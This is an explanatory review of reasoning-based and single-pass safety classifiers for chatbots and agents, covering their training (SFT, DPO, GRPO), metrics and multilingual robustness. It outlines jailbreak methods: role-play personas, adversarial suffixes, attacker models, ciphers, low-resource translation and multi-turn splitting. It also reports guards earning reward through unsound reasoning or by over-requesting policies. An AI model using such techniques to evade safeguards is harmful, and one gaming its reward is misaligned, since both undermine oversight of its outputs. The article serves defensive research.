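# Reasoning-based safety classifiers for detecting jailbreak prompts across languages

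## What safety classifiers do and how they are trained

A guard model is a classifier, separate from the language model it protects, that labels the text going into or coming out of that model as safe or harmful. A company that runs a chatbot can use a guard to check each user's message before the chatbot answers, or to check each answer before the user gets it. When the guard labels something harmful, the system withholds the text and usually sends a stock apology instead. Most guards are fairly small language models that developers have trained further for this job. Since 2025, many guards write out some reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they give a verdict. These are called reasoning guards, and guards that give a verdict directly are called single-pass guards. Researchers disagree about whether the written reasoning helps, and about what makes a guard work in languages missing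 from its training data.

### What a guard reads and returns

Chatbots already refuse many harmful requests because their developers train them to, so a guard is a second line of defence. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, points out that an attack succeeds only if the guard lets the text through and the protected model also produces something harmful. A guard can therefore miss a harmful prompt without any harm resulting, so its miss rate is not the failure rate of the whole system. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) notes a practical advantage of guards, which is that they filter without changing the model behind them, so a developer can update either one separately.

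Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, December 2023) is a good example of a safety classifier. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what each one allows and forbids, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model returns "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories on a new line. Each of those two words is a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. The probability of that first token also serves as a score, so an operator can make the guard stricter or looser by moving a cut-off. The operator can also change the list of categories. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the list and relabelled the example "safe", so that the model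 would learn to apply whatever policy it was given.

Judging a prompt and judging a response are different tasks, and Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to separate them. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, so a harmless prompt gets a harmful response. It is just as common for a harmful prompt to get a safe response because the model refuses. A classifier that sees only the prompt has to predict whether the response will be harmful. A classifier that sees the response can judge the actual text, but only after the model has generated it, and if the chatbot shows its answer word by word, the user may already have read half.

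Neither label shows whether the protected model refused. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. One model explains how, and another refuses, saying it can't give instructions for violence. Both replies are harmless, so a response classifier passes both, although the second didn't help the user. Rao and colleagues therefore trained their guard on three separate questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Later guards keep this division, including the one in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which outputs a separate line about refusal when it classifies a response. It also has a middle label, "controversial", for text that one reasonable policy would allow and another would not.

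### Jailbreak prompts and the language problem

A jailbreak prompt is worded or disguised so that a model, or its guard, fails to treat a harmful request as harmful. Wang and colleagues describe several ways of making one. People write some by hand, for instance by telling the model to play a character with no scruples. Search algorithms find others, often strings of odd characters that make the model more likely to comply when added to a request. A second language model can also write the prompt and revise it after each failure. Attackers also hide the request in a cipher, in substituted words or in another language, or spread it over several messages that each look harmless alone.

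Disguising a harmful request can fool a guard as well as a chatbot. Rao and colleagues tested four open guards on 500 prompts, half of them harmful, and found that the guards did decently on direct requests but struggled with disguised ones. Flagging every prompt that looks like a trick would also block harmless requests, since people sometimes wrap those in role-play and strange framings too. WildGuard's training data therefore includes both kinds. Among the prompts that come without a response, 11,289 are disguised and harmful, and 11,411 are disguised and harmless. In its developers' test, putting WildGuard around a chatbot cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

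Translation is one of the easiest ways to disguise a harmful request. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put the 520 harmful instructions in the AdvBench test set into twelve languages, gave them to GPT-4 and judged the replies by hand. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English, but with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. Both are low-resource languages, meaning that little text in them is available for training models. Another 30% of the Zulu replies were neither harmful nor refusals, and many such replies were nonsense or missed the point of the request. The rate was no higher than 15% in any of the eight better-resourced languages tested. The figure usually quoted from this study, 79%, counts an instruction as a success if GPT-4 complied in any one of four low-resource languages. That is a fair model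 of an attacker who keeps trying, but it isn't the rate for any single language.

Yong and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch in generalization, in which GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu to be useful but its safety training didn't generalize to Zulu.

All of this describes a model from June 2023 and no longer applies to the leading chatbots. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran MultiJail, another multilingual test from 2023, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference between low- and high-resource languages was within one percentage point. However, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found GPT-5.1 clearly weaker in Hausa, while Claude 4.5 Opus did better in Hausa than in English. Models with downloadable weights still have the problem. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translated prompts jailbroke Olmo, Gemma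 and two Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the gap persists.

Guards are probably more like the open models than the frontier ones. They are small, and their training data is often English. Three of the five earlier guards that Yang and colleagues used for comparison were trained only on English examples. The 2023 result may therefore now apply more to guards than to the best of the models they protect.

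### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a safety classifier checks 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are harmful. It flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 45 of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags (90 of 100, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful (90 of 135, or 67%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe prompts that the guard wrongly flags (45 of 900, or 5%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two. Here it is 2 × 0.90 × 0.67 / (0.90 + 0.67), or about 0.77. Papers often multiply it by 100.

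The main score reported for guards is usually F1, which depends on how many of the test prompts are harmful. If the same guard screens 1,000 prompts of which only 10 are harmful, it catches 9 and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 safe ones. Precision drops to 15% and F1 to about 0.26, although the guard is as good as before. An F1 score from a test set with a high share of harmful prompts is therefore a poor guide to how many of the flags an operator sees in ordinary traffic will be false alarms.

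Recall and FPR don't depend on the mix in this way, but they rise and fall together. A stricter cut-off catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) therefore fixes the FPR at a tolerable level and measures recall at the corresponding cut-off. This requires a guard with graded scores, because if nearly all scores are 0 or 1, the operator can change little by moving the cut-off.

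A classifier's score also depends on what counts as harmful. When evaluators treat Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, its largest version scores an F1 of 68.9 on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, and 91.4 on Aegis, another test set. When they treat it as safe, the same outputs score 82.8 and 76.0. Human annotators don't fully agree either. When three of them labelled WildGuard's test prompts as harmful or not, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gap of a point or two between classifiers on a single test is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

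### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers nearly always start from a general language model and apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to reproduce example outputs. Each example pairs an input with the desired output. The model assigns a probability to every token of that output, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise those probabilities. It does this by minimizing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole output and reaches zero only when that probability is 1.

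A single-pass guard can be trained to output just one word and a category, but a reasoning guard is trained to output a reasoning trace followed by a verdict, so its training data must include traces. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), for example, had GPT-4o write the traces after showing it the correct labels. The loss covers every token of the output, so if the trace runs to a hundred tokens and the verdict to two or three, most of the training effort goes into imitating the prose of the trace rather than producing the verdict.

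SFT alone can produce a strong guard. The Qwen Team trained the main version of Qwen3Guard with only SFT, on 1.19 million examples. The mix of examples matters as well as their number. When the team changed the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 to 2:1, the guard let through some borderline texts that it had previously flagged. A developer can therefore shift the balance between missed harm and false alarms, perhaps unintentionally, without changing a cut-off.

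The weakness of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is that its training data contains only good outputs, so the model never sees its own mistakes labeled as mistakes.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also trains the model on wrong outputs. Each training example has an input and two outputs, one better and one worse, and training makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one. For a guard, the better output ends in the correct verdict and the worse one ends in the wrong verdict. Liu and colleagues get both by having their guard answer the same input several times.

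Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse)) ] )

P is the probability that the model being trained gives an output. P₀ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the one that SFT produced. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the probability of the better output rises relative to that of the worse one. A larger value of the constant β keeps the model closer to the reference.

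The formula also gives some pairs more weight than others. A pair that the model currently ranks the wrong way round produces a larger update, and a pair that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin produces almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a model to degenerate.

DPO needs no separate scoring model and no new outputs during training, so it takes little compute. But its preference pairs become outdated, because they show the mistakes the model made before DPO began, and after a while the model makes different ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) tested the effect of outdated data in mathematics, using a simpler method that trains a model on its own correct answers. The version that kept drawing fresh answers from the current model did about as well at first as the version that used old answers, but much better later in training.

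### Group relative policy optimization

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. At each training step, the current model generates several new answers to the same prompt, and a rule or a scoring model gives each answer a reward. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. For a guard, the simplest reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Yang and colleagues train their guard with SFT and then GRPO, and they add other rewards, including one for giving the verdict in the proper format.

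The comparison with the group goes into a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a guard judges a harmful prompt eight times and is right six times, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct output then has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one an advantage of −1.73, so each mistake weighs more in the update than each correct output. In the basic version, every token of an output receives the same advantage. If the reward checks only the verdict, a trace full of bad arguments gets full credit as long as its verdict is correct.

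An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how well the model is likely to do on a given prompt. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory the second network would need, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

GRPO limits how much the model changes in two ways. One is clipping, which limits how much the model can gain from one batch of outputs. For each token, training compares the probability under the updated model with the probability under the model that wrote the output. Once that ratio has moved by more than a set amount in the favoured direction, typically 20%, moving it further earns no more credit. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and several universities, shows that this restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise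 only to 0.012 before it reaches the limit. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore makes it hard for unlikely tokens to become likely, and the model can end up writing nearly the same thing every time. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% for this reason.

The second brake is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and is meant to stop the model from increasing its reward in ways that make it no longer behave like a sensible language model. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies the divergence by 0.04. *DAPO* drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

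A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group whose outputs all score the same. If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The second case is worse, because those are the prompts where the guard most needs help. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G outputs are right. For a group of eight, this is 0.5 when the outputs split evenly, 0.33 when seven are right, and 0 when all of them agree. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems.

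The problem may well be worse for guards. A group of G outputs is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of being right on a given prompt. If SFT has brought a guard to 95% on some prompt, about two thirds of its groups of eight on that prompt will be unanimous, and the computation used to produce them is wasted. *DAPO* discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding this step to the rest of the recipe raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. DPO has a similar problem, since each pair needs one right and one wrong output. With either method, improving a decent guard requires finding prompts that it still gets right only some of the time.

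### Three views of what a guard needs

Liu and colleagues argue that a guard should learn to reason because it will then judge more accurately, explain its verdicts, and better handle harms that fit none of its fixed categories. Other developers focus on language coverage. *PolyGuard* (2025), for example, has a training set of 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. Yang and colleagues do some of both. Na doubts that reasoning is needed, describing moderation as a "bounded labeling decision" with a handful of possible answers, unlike the long mathematical problems on which written reasoning has proved useful. Na argues that a small single-pass classifier can make that decision with about a hundredth of the computation.

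## The case for reasoning before judging

Liu and colleagues see three weaknesses in earlier guards. Plain instruction tuning limits the guards' reasoning and therefore their accuracy. The guards output only a label, so an operator gets no reason for a verdict. They also handle new kinds of harm badly because they rely on hand-written harm categories. A guard that first writes out the request in a text and why it might be harmful should do better on all three.

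In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning helps with new harms, because a single-pass guard needs training examples of every sort of misuse, while a guard that reasons can analyse a case unlike any it has seen. A guard trained on violence and illegal tactics but not intellectual property will probably pass the question "How can I download Netflix shows without paying?" A guard that can reason could work out that the question breaks a rule against copyright violations, even if it had never seen that rule before. They also report that ShieldGemma, a Google guard trained on four harm categories, wrongly passed a test prompt from someone who wanted to live secretly in an abandoned ski lodge to avoid paying rent.

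These claims need different kinds of evidence. An F1 score is enough to test accuracy. Testing whether a guard detects new harms requires categories or policies that were absent from its training. Explanations are the hardest to test, because they are only useful if they are correct, and F1 doesn't measure that.

### GuardReasoner

Liu and colleagues started from four existing datasets of prompts and responses that had labels but no reasoning. They gave GPT-4o each example with its correct labels and asked it to write the steps that lead to them. They told it to think step by step, keep each step as small as possible, make the reasoning agree with the conclusion and follow a set format. This produced 127,544 examples with 460,659 reasoning steps, an average of about 3.6 per example. About two thirds of the examples come from WildGuard's training data.

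GPT-4o was given the label before it wrote each trace, so the traces justify a verdict that was already fixed. This method takes little work and guarantees that each trace reaches the correct verdict if the label is correct. If the label is wrong, GPT-4o argues for the wrong verdict, and the guard learns from that argument.

The first training stage is SFT, on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each example the loss is:

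loss = −log P(trace, verdict | instruction, prompt, response)

The guard doesn't get the label as input, so it has to produce both the trace and the verdict from the text alone.

The second stage uses inputs that the guard gets right only some of the time. The SFT model answers each training input several times, with sampling settings that make the answers vary. Liu and colleagues keep the inputs with both right and wrong answers, since a preference pair needs one of each. To find more, they train three further models on different subsets of the data and add the inputs on which those models give mixed answers. This gave them about 15,000 pairs for the 8B model.

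They pick the two outputs of each pair at random and train with the DPO loss, adding a weight α:

loss = −α × log σ(A − B)

A and B are the usual DPO terms for the right and the wrong output, each β times the logarithm of P/P₀. The weight depends on how often the guard failed on that input:

α = 1 + Norm(number wrong − number right, γ)

Norm rescales the difference to lie between −γ and γ. Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.2, so the weights run from 0.8 to 1.2. This favors hard cases fairly gently, since the hardest inputs count at most one and a half times as much as the easiest. They also mix the SFT loss back in during this stage to keep the model from collapsing.

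They tested the result on 13 test sets covering harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. These are the F1 scores, with GPT-4o also prompted to reason before answering:

| Guard | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.1 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 84.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning | 78.0 | 74.5 | 83.4 | 78.6 |
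| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.5 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 63.3 |

Liu and colleagues emphasize GuardReasoner's lead of more than 20 points over Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model, and its lead over GPT-4o, which produced the reasoning traces GuardReasoner was trained on. (They report the second lead as 5.74 points, but the difference between their scores is 5.47.) The comparison with WildGuard, a single-pass guard from 2024, is more telling, because GuardReasoner leads it by only about two points.

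GuardReasoner's ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, seems to show a much bigger effect. An 8B model averaged 67.5 when trained on the four datasets without reasoning traces and 83.3 when trained with them. But a single-pass model trained on WildGuard's data alone averaged 78.9, so adding the other three datasets lowered the single-pass average by 11 points, mostly because the score on refusals fell from 87.7 to 56.6. More data shouldn't hurt that much, so something was probably wrong with the mixture. Measured against the better baseline, the gain from reasoning is about 4.5 points. Later comparisons that train the same base model on the same data with and without reasoning have also challenged GuardReasoner's advantage.

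The evidence on jailbreaks is also thin. GuardReasoner's largest lead is on ToxicChat, where it beats the next best model by 5.4 points, and Liu and colleagues infer from this that it is more robust to attacks. But it beats WildGuard by only 0.3 points on WildGuard's test set, which also contains disguised prompts.

To test the explanations, Liu and colleagues showed three annotators GuardReasoner's verdict and reasoning trace for cases where the verdict disagreed with the test label. The annotators then relabelled the cases. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while GPT-4o's rose from 78.0 to 81.3. The annotators checked only GuardReasoner's apparent errors, so every change was in its favour, and they had just read an argument for its verdict. The explanations may well have helped them find real labelling mistakes, but a fairer test would include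 cases where GuardReasoner agreed with the label, or hide the trace from some of the annotators.

GuardReasoner is no longer clearly ahead of single-pass guards. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with newer guards on nine sets of text prompts. GuardReasoner 8B scored 80.8. Qwen3Guard 8B, trained on about nine times as many examples, scored 84.2 when its "controversial" label counted as safe and 76.8 when it counted as unsafe.

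### Rewarding correct verdicts

A guard trained by SFT learns to imitate its teacher's traces, whether or not that style of reasoning suits it. In reinforcement learning, the guard writes its own traces, and training makes those that end in a correct verdict more likely. Zheng and colleagues skip SFT and use GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 public examples. The instructions list 18 harm categories and require step-by-step reasoning between two tags, followed by a final answer in a box.

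For each input, the guard samples several outputs, and a simple program gives each one a reward:

reward = α × format + (1 − α) × accuracy

Format is 1 if the output has reasoning followed by a single answer, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is 1 if the format is correct and the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise. Suppose α, the weight on format, is 0.1 and the guard samples three outputs. A well-formed output with the right verdict gets a reward of 1, a well-formed output with the wrong verdict gets 0.1, and an output without reasoning gets 0. The mean is 0.37. RSafe uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.63, −0.27 and −0.37. The output without reasoning gets the lowest advantage even if its verdict is right. The program checks only that the reasoning is present, not whether its content is sound.

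Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on WildGuard's test set, which it had not trained on, to see how it handles unfamiliar categories and attacks. RSafe had a higher F1 than Llama Guard on the disguised prompts (0.668 against 0.609) but a lower one on the plain prompts (0.845 against 0.872), and both scored 0.772 overall.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced RSafe's list of categories with the test set's own list, its F1 rose to 0.717 on disguised prompts, 0.899 on plain ones and 0.823 overall, with no further training. This is good evidence that RSafe can use a policy that is new to it. It is weaker evidence that reasoning makes this possible, because Llama Guard also accepts a new list and the comparison did not test it with this one. WildGuard, which trained on matching data, scored 0.889 on the same test in Liu and colleagues' evaluation. Supplying the policy closed slightly less than half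 of the gap between RSafe and a guard that had seen similar prompts in training.

Reasoning also helps in the ablation, though unevenly. The full RSafe averages an F1 of 0.82 across six other test sets, compared with 0.71 without reasoning and 0.70 without reinforcement learning. More than half of the gain from reasoning comes from XSTest, where F1 rises from 0.474 to 0.816. On OpenAI's moderation test, the version without reasoning scores slightly higher.

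Zheng and colleagues note two limits of their approach. Without SFT, the guard can reason only as well as its base model allows. Its ability to take new policies also depends on users being able to describe what it should look for, and users, like developers, may fail to think of a new harm.

In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) vary the policies during training as well. They argue that repeating the same 18 categories in every training prompt does little to teach the guard to use them. Their training data draws on 19 lists with a total of 167 policies, including human resources rules from 11 technology companies and rules for education. Each prompt shows a sample of the policies, always including the one the text violates, and some prompts add a category called "others". The guard must give a verdict and name the violated policy.

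Training begins with a small round of SFT on 1,383 traces, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after seeing the correct labels. GRPO follows, with this reward:

reward = format × (α₁ × verdict + α₂ × category)

The verdict and category terms are each 1 if correct and 0 if not, and α₁ and α₂ add up to 1. The format term is 0 if the output is malformed, mixes languages or repeats itself. It is 0.5 if the guard writes so much after its trace that the whole output is at least 2.5 times as long as the trace, and 1 otherwise. Because this term multiplies the rest, a well-formatted output with the wrong verdict and category scores zero, whereas RSafe's reward gives it partial credit for its format.

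Li and colleagues then tested several models on four test sets whose policy lists were not used in GSPR's training. They also retrained RSafe on GSPR's data to make the comparison fairer.

| Model | Correct verdicts (%) | Correct categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no guard training | 86.9 | 54.5 |
| RSafe on Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 25.2 |
| GSPR's prompts with RSafe's rewards | 92.8 | 74.1 |
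| GSPR on Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no guard training | 92.7 | 76.5 |
| GSPR on Qwen3-8B | 93.1 | 79.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 91.8 | 6.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 86.0 | 0.0 |

GSPR is much better than RSafe at naming the violated policy, but most of the improvement comes from the varied prompts, and the new rewards and the round of SFT add only a few points. The advantage in verdicts is about one point. The base model matters a lot as well: Qwen3-8B without any guard training does nearly as well as the finished guard. (The very low category scores of the last two guards partly reflect their fixed output formats, which don't let them name a policy from a new list.)

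GuardReasoner's result is evidence against the claim that reasoning helps with new harms. It writes a reasoning trace for every input, yet it gave fewer correct verdicts than any other open model in the test and was nearly six points behind Llama Guard 3, which writes no trace. A trace alone evidently doesn't make a guard good at unfamiliar policies. A strong base model and training on many different policies probably matter more.

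OpenAI uses the same general approach in larger models. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two versions of the company's open gpt-oss models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that read a developer's policy each time they run. OpenAI developed the approach with reinforcement fine-tuning on policy labelling, rewarding the model for matching correct human judgments. It argues that reasoning adds flexibility because the developer can revise the policy without retraining the classifier. In Li and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar policies, the 20-billion-parameter version gave the correct verdict 89.0% of the time, less often than several guards under half its size, and named the right category 71.2% of the time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* evaluates the models in several languages, but that evaluation covers ordinary chat and doesn't directly measure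 how well they classify text under a policy.

### What a label reward cannot check

A reward that checks only the label can reward bad reasoning. If a guard model flags a request for help with tax fraud but describes it as violent, the output still gets full marks. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where reinforcement learning on written reasoning first did well, because a bad derivation rarely produces the right number. When there are only two possible labels, a random guess is right half the time.

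Lucky guesses alone would do limited damage. Suppose a guard generates eight outputs for a harmful prompt, four from sound reasoning and four from guesses. About two of the guesses will be right, and standard GRPO will give them the same advantage as the four sound outputs, +0.58. But the same kind of guessing will be wrong on other prompts and lose that advantage, so training over many prompts should favor sound reasoning. Bad reasoning that is reliably right on the training data is a more serious problem. If most of the role-play prompts in a training set are harmful, a trace containing the reasoning "this is role-play, so it is harmful" will be rewarded repeatedly. The same reasoning will then fail on a harmless story, and this failure can't be predicted from the reward.

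Li and colleagues' results show that a safety classifier can reach the right verdict without identifying the right reason. On HEx-PHI, one of their four unfamiliar test sets, GSPR on Qwen2.5-7B gave the right verdict for 97% of prompts but named the right category for only 58%. It therefore correctly called roughly four prompts in ten harmful while giving a different reason from the official one. Some of these will be reasonable disagreements, since harm categories overlap. But GSPR was rewarded in training for naming the right category, and a guard trained on verdicts alone may be even less likely to do so.

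The reasoning trace can also start to mix languages. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RSafe's method, 25% of its outputs switched between English and Chinese, and 32% did with GSPR's prompts and RSafe's rewards. With a penalty for mixing languages, 16% of outputs still did so. The figure fell to almost zero only after the initial round of SFT. The problem hardly appeared on Qwen2.5-7B, so a reward that seems safe with one base model may not be safe with another. Requiring each output to stay in one language also leaves open which language a multilingual guard should use.

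SFT doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to check the teacher's traces. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, a study from NVIDIA, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write traces from known labels, and they read 100 of these by hand. They often found repetition, overlong reasoning and open references to the label the model had been given. They filtered the traces for these faults, but they list as a limitation that they didn't thoroughly check whether the reasoning was correct. Zhu and colleagues go a little further and have a language model audit and revise each trace in up to three rounds. That should remove some bad arguments from the training data, although it relies on another model's judgment.

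Traces can still be useful. An operator who reads that a guard flagged a prompt about tax for "violence" learns that the guard misread the prompt, which they couldn't tell from a bare label. But a trace from these guards should be treated as a hint about the verdict that someone can check, and OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a section on hallucinated chains of thought.

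### More detailed rewards

Two guards from 2026 give the model more information about what it got wrong. Both evaluate agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system. The guard reads a record of what the agent did and decides whether the agent broke the rules. Which rule applies matters even more in this setting, because sending a document may be fine in one company and forbidden in another.

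*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard on 10,939 examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some groups of examples keep the agent's behaviour the same and change a rule so that the correct verdict changes too, while others keep the rules the same and change the behaviour. The guard has to read the policy to do well on such data, because remembering which actions look bad isn't enough. It writes an analysis and then lists every rule the agent broke.

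Their reward gives 1 for exactly the right list and −1 for an invalid output. A list with the right rules in the wrong order gets between 0.8 and 0.95. Any other list gets a score based on its overlap with the correct one:

reward = −0.5 + F_set + 0.25 × F_seq

F_set is the F1 score between the two sets of rules, and F_seq is a similar score that also takes account of order. If the agent broke rules 2 and 5 and the guard lists only rule 2, both scores are 0.67 and the reward is 0.33. If the guard lists only rule 7, the reward is −0.5. A plain right-or-wrong reward would treat these two answers alike. (Feng and colleagues also subtract a small penalty, at most 0.05, from inexact answers that run long.)

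AdaGuard also weights tokens unequally, always giving the analysis one third of the total weight and the verdict two thirds. In an output with 200 tokens of analysis and 10 tokens of verdict, each verdict token therefore counts 40 times as much as each analysis token. With equal weights, the verdict would get less than 5% of the total.

Within each part, a second model adjusts the token weights. It reads the output up to each token and predicts the final reward. If the output scored above its group's average, tokens where the prediction rises get more weight. If it scored below average, tokens where the prediction falls get more. The aim is to find the sentence where the reasoning went right or wrong. The adjustment is small, multiplying each token's weight by between 0.5 and 1.5 before the weights are rescaled to keep the one-third and two-thirds split. Feng and colleagues don't treat the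 adjustment as proof that a particular token caused the result.

The benefit is modest and depends on model size. On DynaBench, a test set with rules from another source, the reinforcement learning stage raised the 8B model's share of exactly correct rule lists from 67.4% to 70.7%. For the 4B model, the share barely changed, and its F1 for detecting any violation fell from 73.2 to 71.8. Feng and colleagues didn't test the reward, the fixed split and the second model separately, so their results don't show which of them helped. They also acknowledge that the reward doesn't check whether the analysis is factually correct.

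Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, reward an earlier step in the reasoning. Their guard starts with a library of policies but sees only a short description of each one. It has to request the policies it thinks are relevant, read them in full, and then write its reasons and a verdict. The reward is:

reward = λ₁ × format + λ₂ × policy + λ₃ × accuracy

The policy term is 1 if the guard requested the policy that the training data marks as applicable. The λ values set the weight of each term. To keep the guard from memorizing positions or names, Jiang and colleagues shuffle and rename the policies and add irrelevant and fake ones. Unlike a label reward, this reward can check whether the guard consulted the right rule before judging.

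During reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which the guard requested the right policy rose from about 94.4% to 98.5%, but the average number of policies it requested also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2. The guard can ask for up to five policies at once, and the policy term doesn't penalize extra requests, so asking for more is an easy way to earn the reward. Jiang and colleagues point out that the guard chose fake policies less than 1% of the time, which shows that it wasn't choosing at random. Even so, some of the improvement probably comes from requesting more policies. A small penalty for each additional policy would help to separate this effect from better selection.

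Learning to choose policies improved the verdicts. The full guard averaged an F1 of 88.2 on six tests of agent safety, against 85.8 for a version trained without the selection step. One of the six tests contains only unsafe examples, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it. Like AdaGuard, RePolicy does not base any reward on whether the written reasons are correct, so it can reward the guard for choosing the right policy even though the guard may still misread that policy.

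### NVIDIA's controlled comparison

Published guards also differ in base model and training data, so comparisons between them don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues held both fixed by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildGuard's data twice, once to output labels directly and once to write a reasoning trace first. The average F1 on nine standard tests was 0.832 without reasoning and 0.841 with it.

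Repeated runs of the reasoning guard varied by only about 0.002, so random sampling of outputs is unlikely to explain the difference. But the difference is small, and two tests account for all of it. Reasoning raised the score on OpenAI's moderation test from 0.724 to 0.793, and on XSTest responses from 0.879 to 0.938. Across the other seven tests, the single-pass guard scored slightly higher on average. On WildGuard's own prompts, which include many jailbreaks, the two guards scored nearly the same, 0.885 without reasoning and 0.882 with it.

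The difference was larger on custom policies, where the average F1 rose from 0.845 to 0.878. Most of the gain came from CoSA, where reasoning raised the average from 0.818 to 0.882. In this test, the rules can contradict what a guard learned in training. For example, a game might permit slurs, or a film production might need graphic descriptions. This result fits well with the argument for reasoning, since a guard that must set aside its usual standards has to work out what the new rules allow.

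On the other custom test, DynaGuardrail, which has rules about topics such as financial and tax advice, the reported averages are 0.871 without reasoning and 0.876 with it. However, the single-pass guard scored higher in three of the four categories, and a plain average of its four scores is 0.885 rather than 0.871, so reasoning may not have helped on this test. The gain on custom policies also didn't carry over to Gemma-3-4B, a smaller base model from Google. With that model, reasoning raised the average on standard tests from 0.807 to 0.830 but hardly changed the average on custom policies, which went from 0.831 to 0.834.

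A guard trained on a mixture of reasoning traces and direct labels scored 0.847 on the standard tests when it answered without writing a trace. Training on reasoning can therefore provide some of the benefit even if the guard never writes a trace in use.

The study also found that training on 5,000 examples with traces matched training on the full set of about 87,000, with an average F1 of 0.842 against 0.841. With 500 examples, the score was about 0.75 after the usual number of passes through the data and 0.828 after 50 passes. Needing fewer examples helps anyone who has to pay for traces or check them by hand. It could also help developers working in languages with few labelled examples, although all the training and testing was in English. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning guards need less data than single-pass ones, but they report results for their single-pass guard only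 on the full training set. Its performance might also have levelled off at 5,000 examples.

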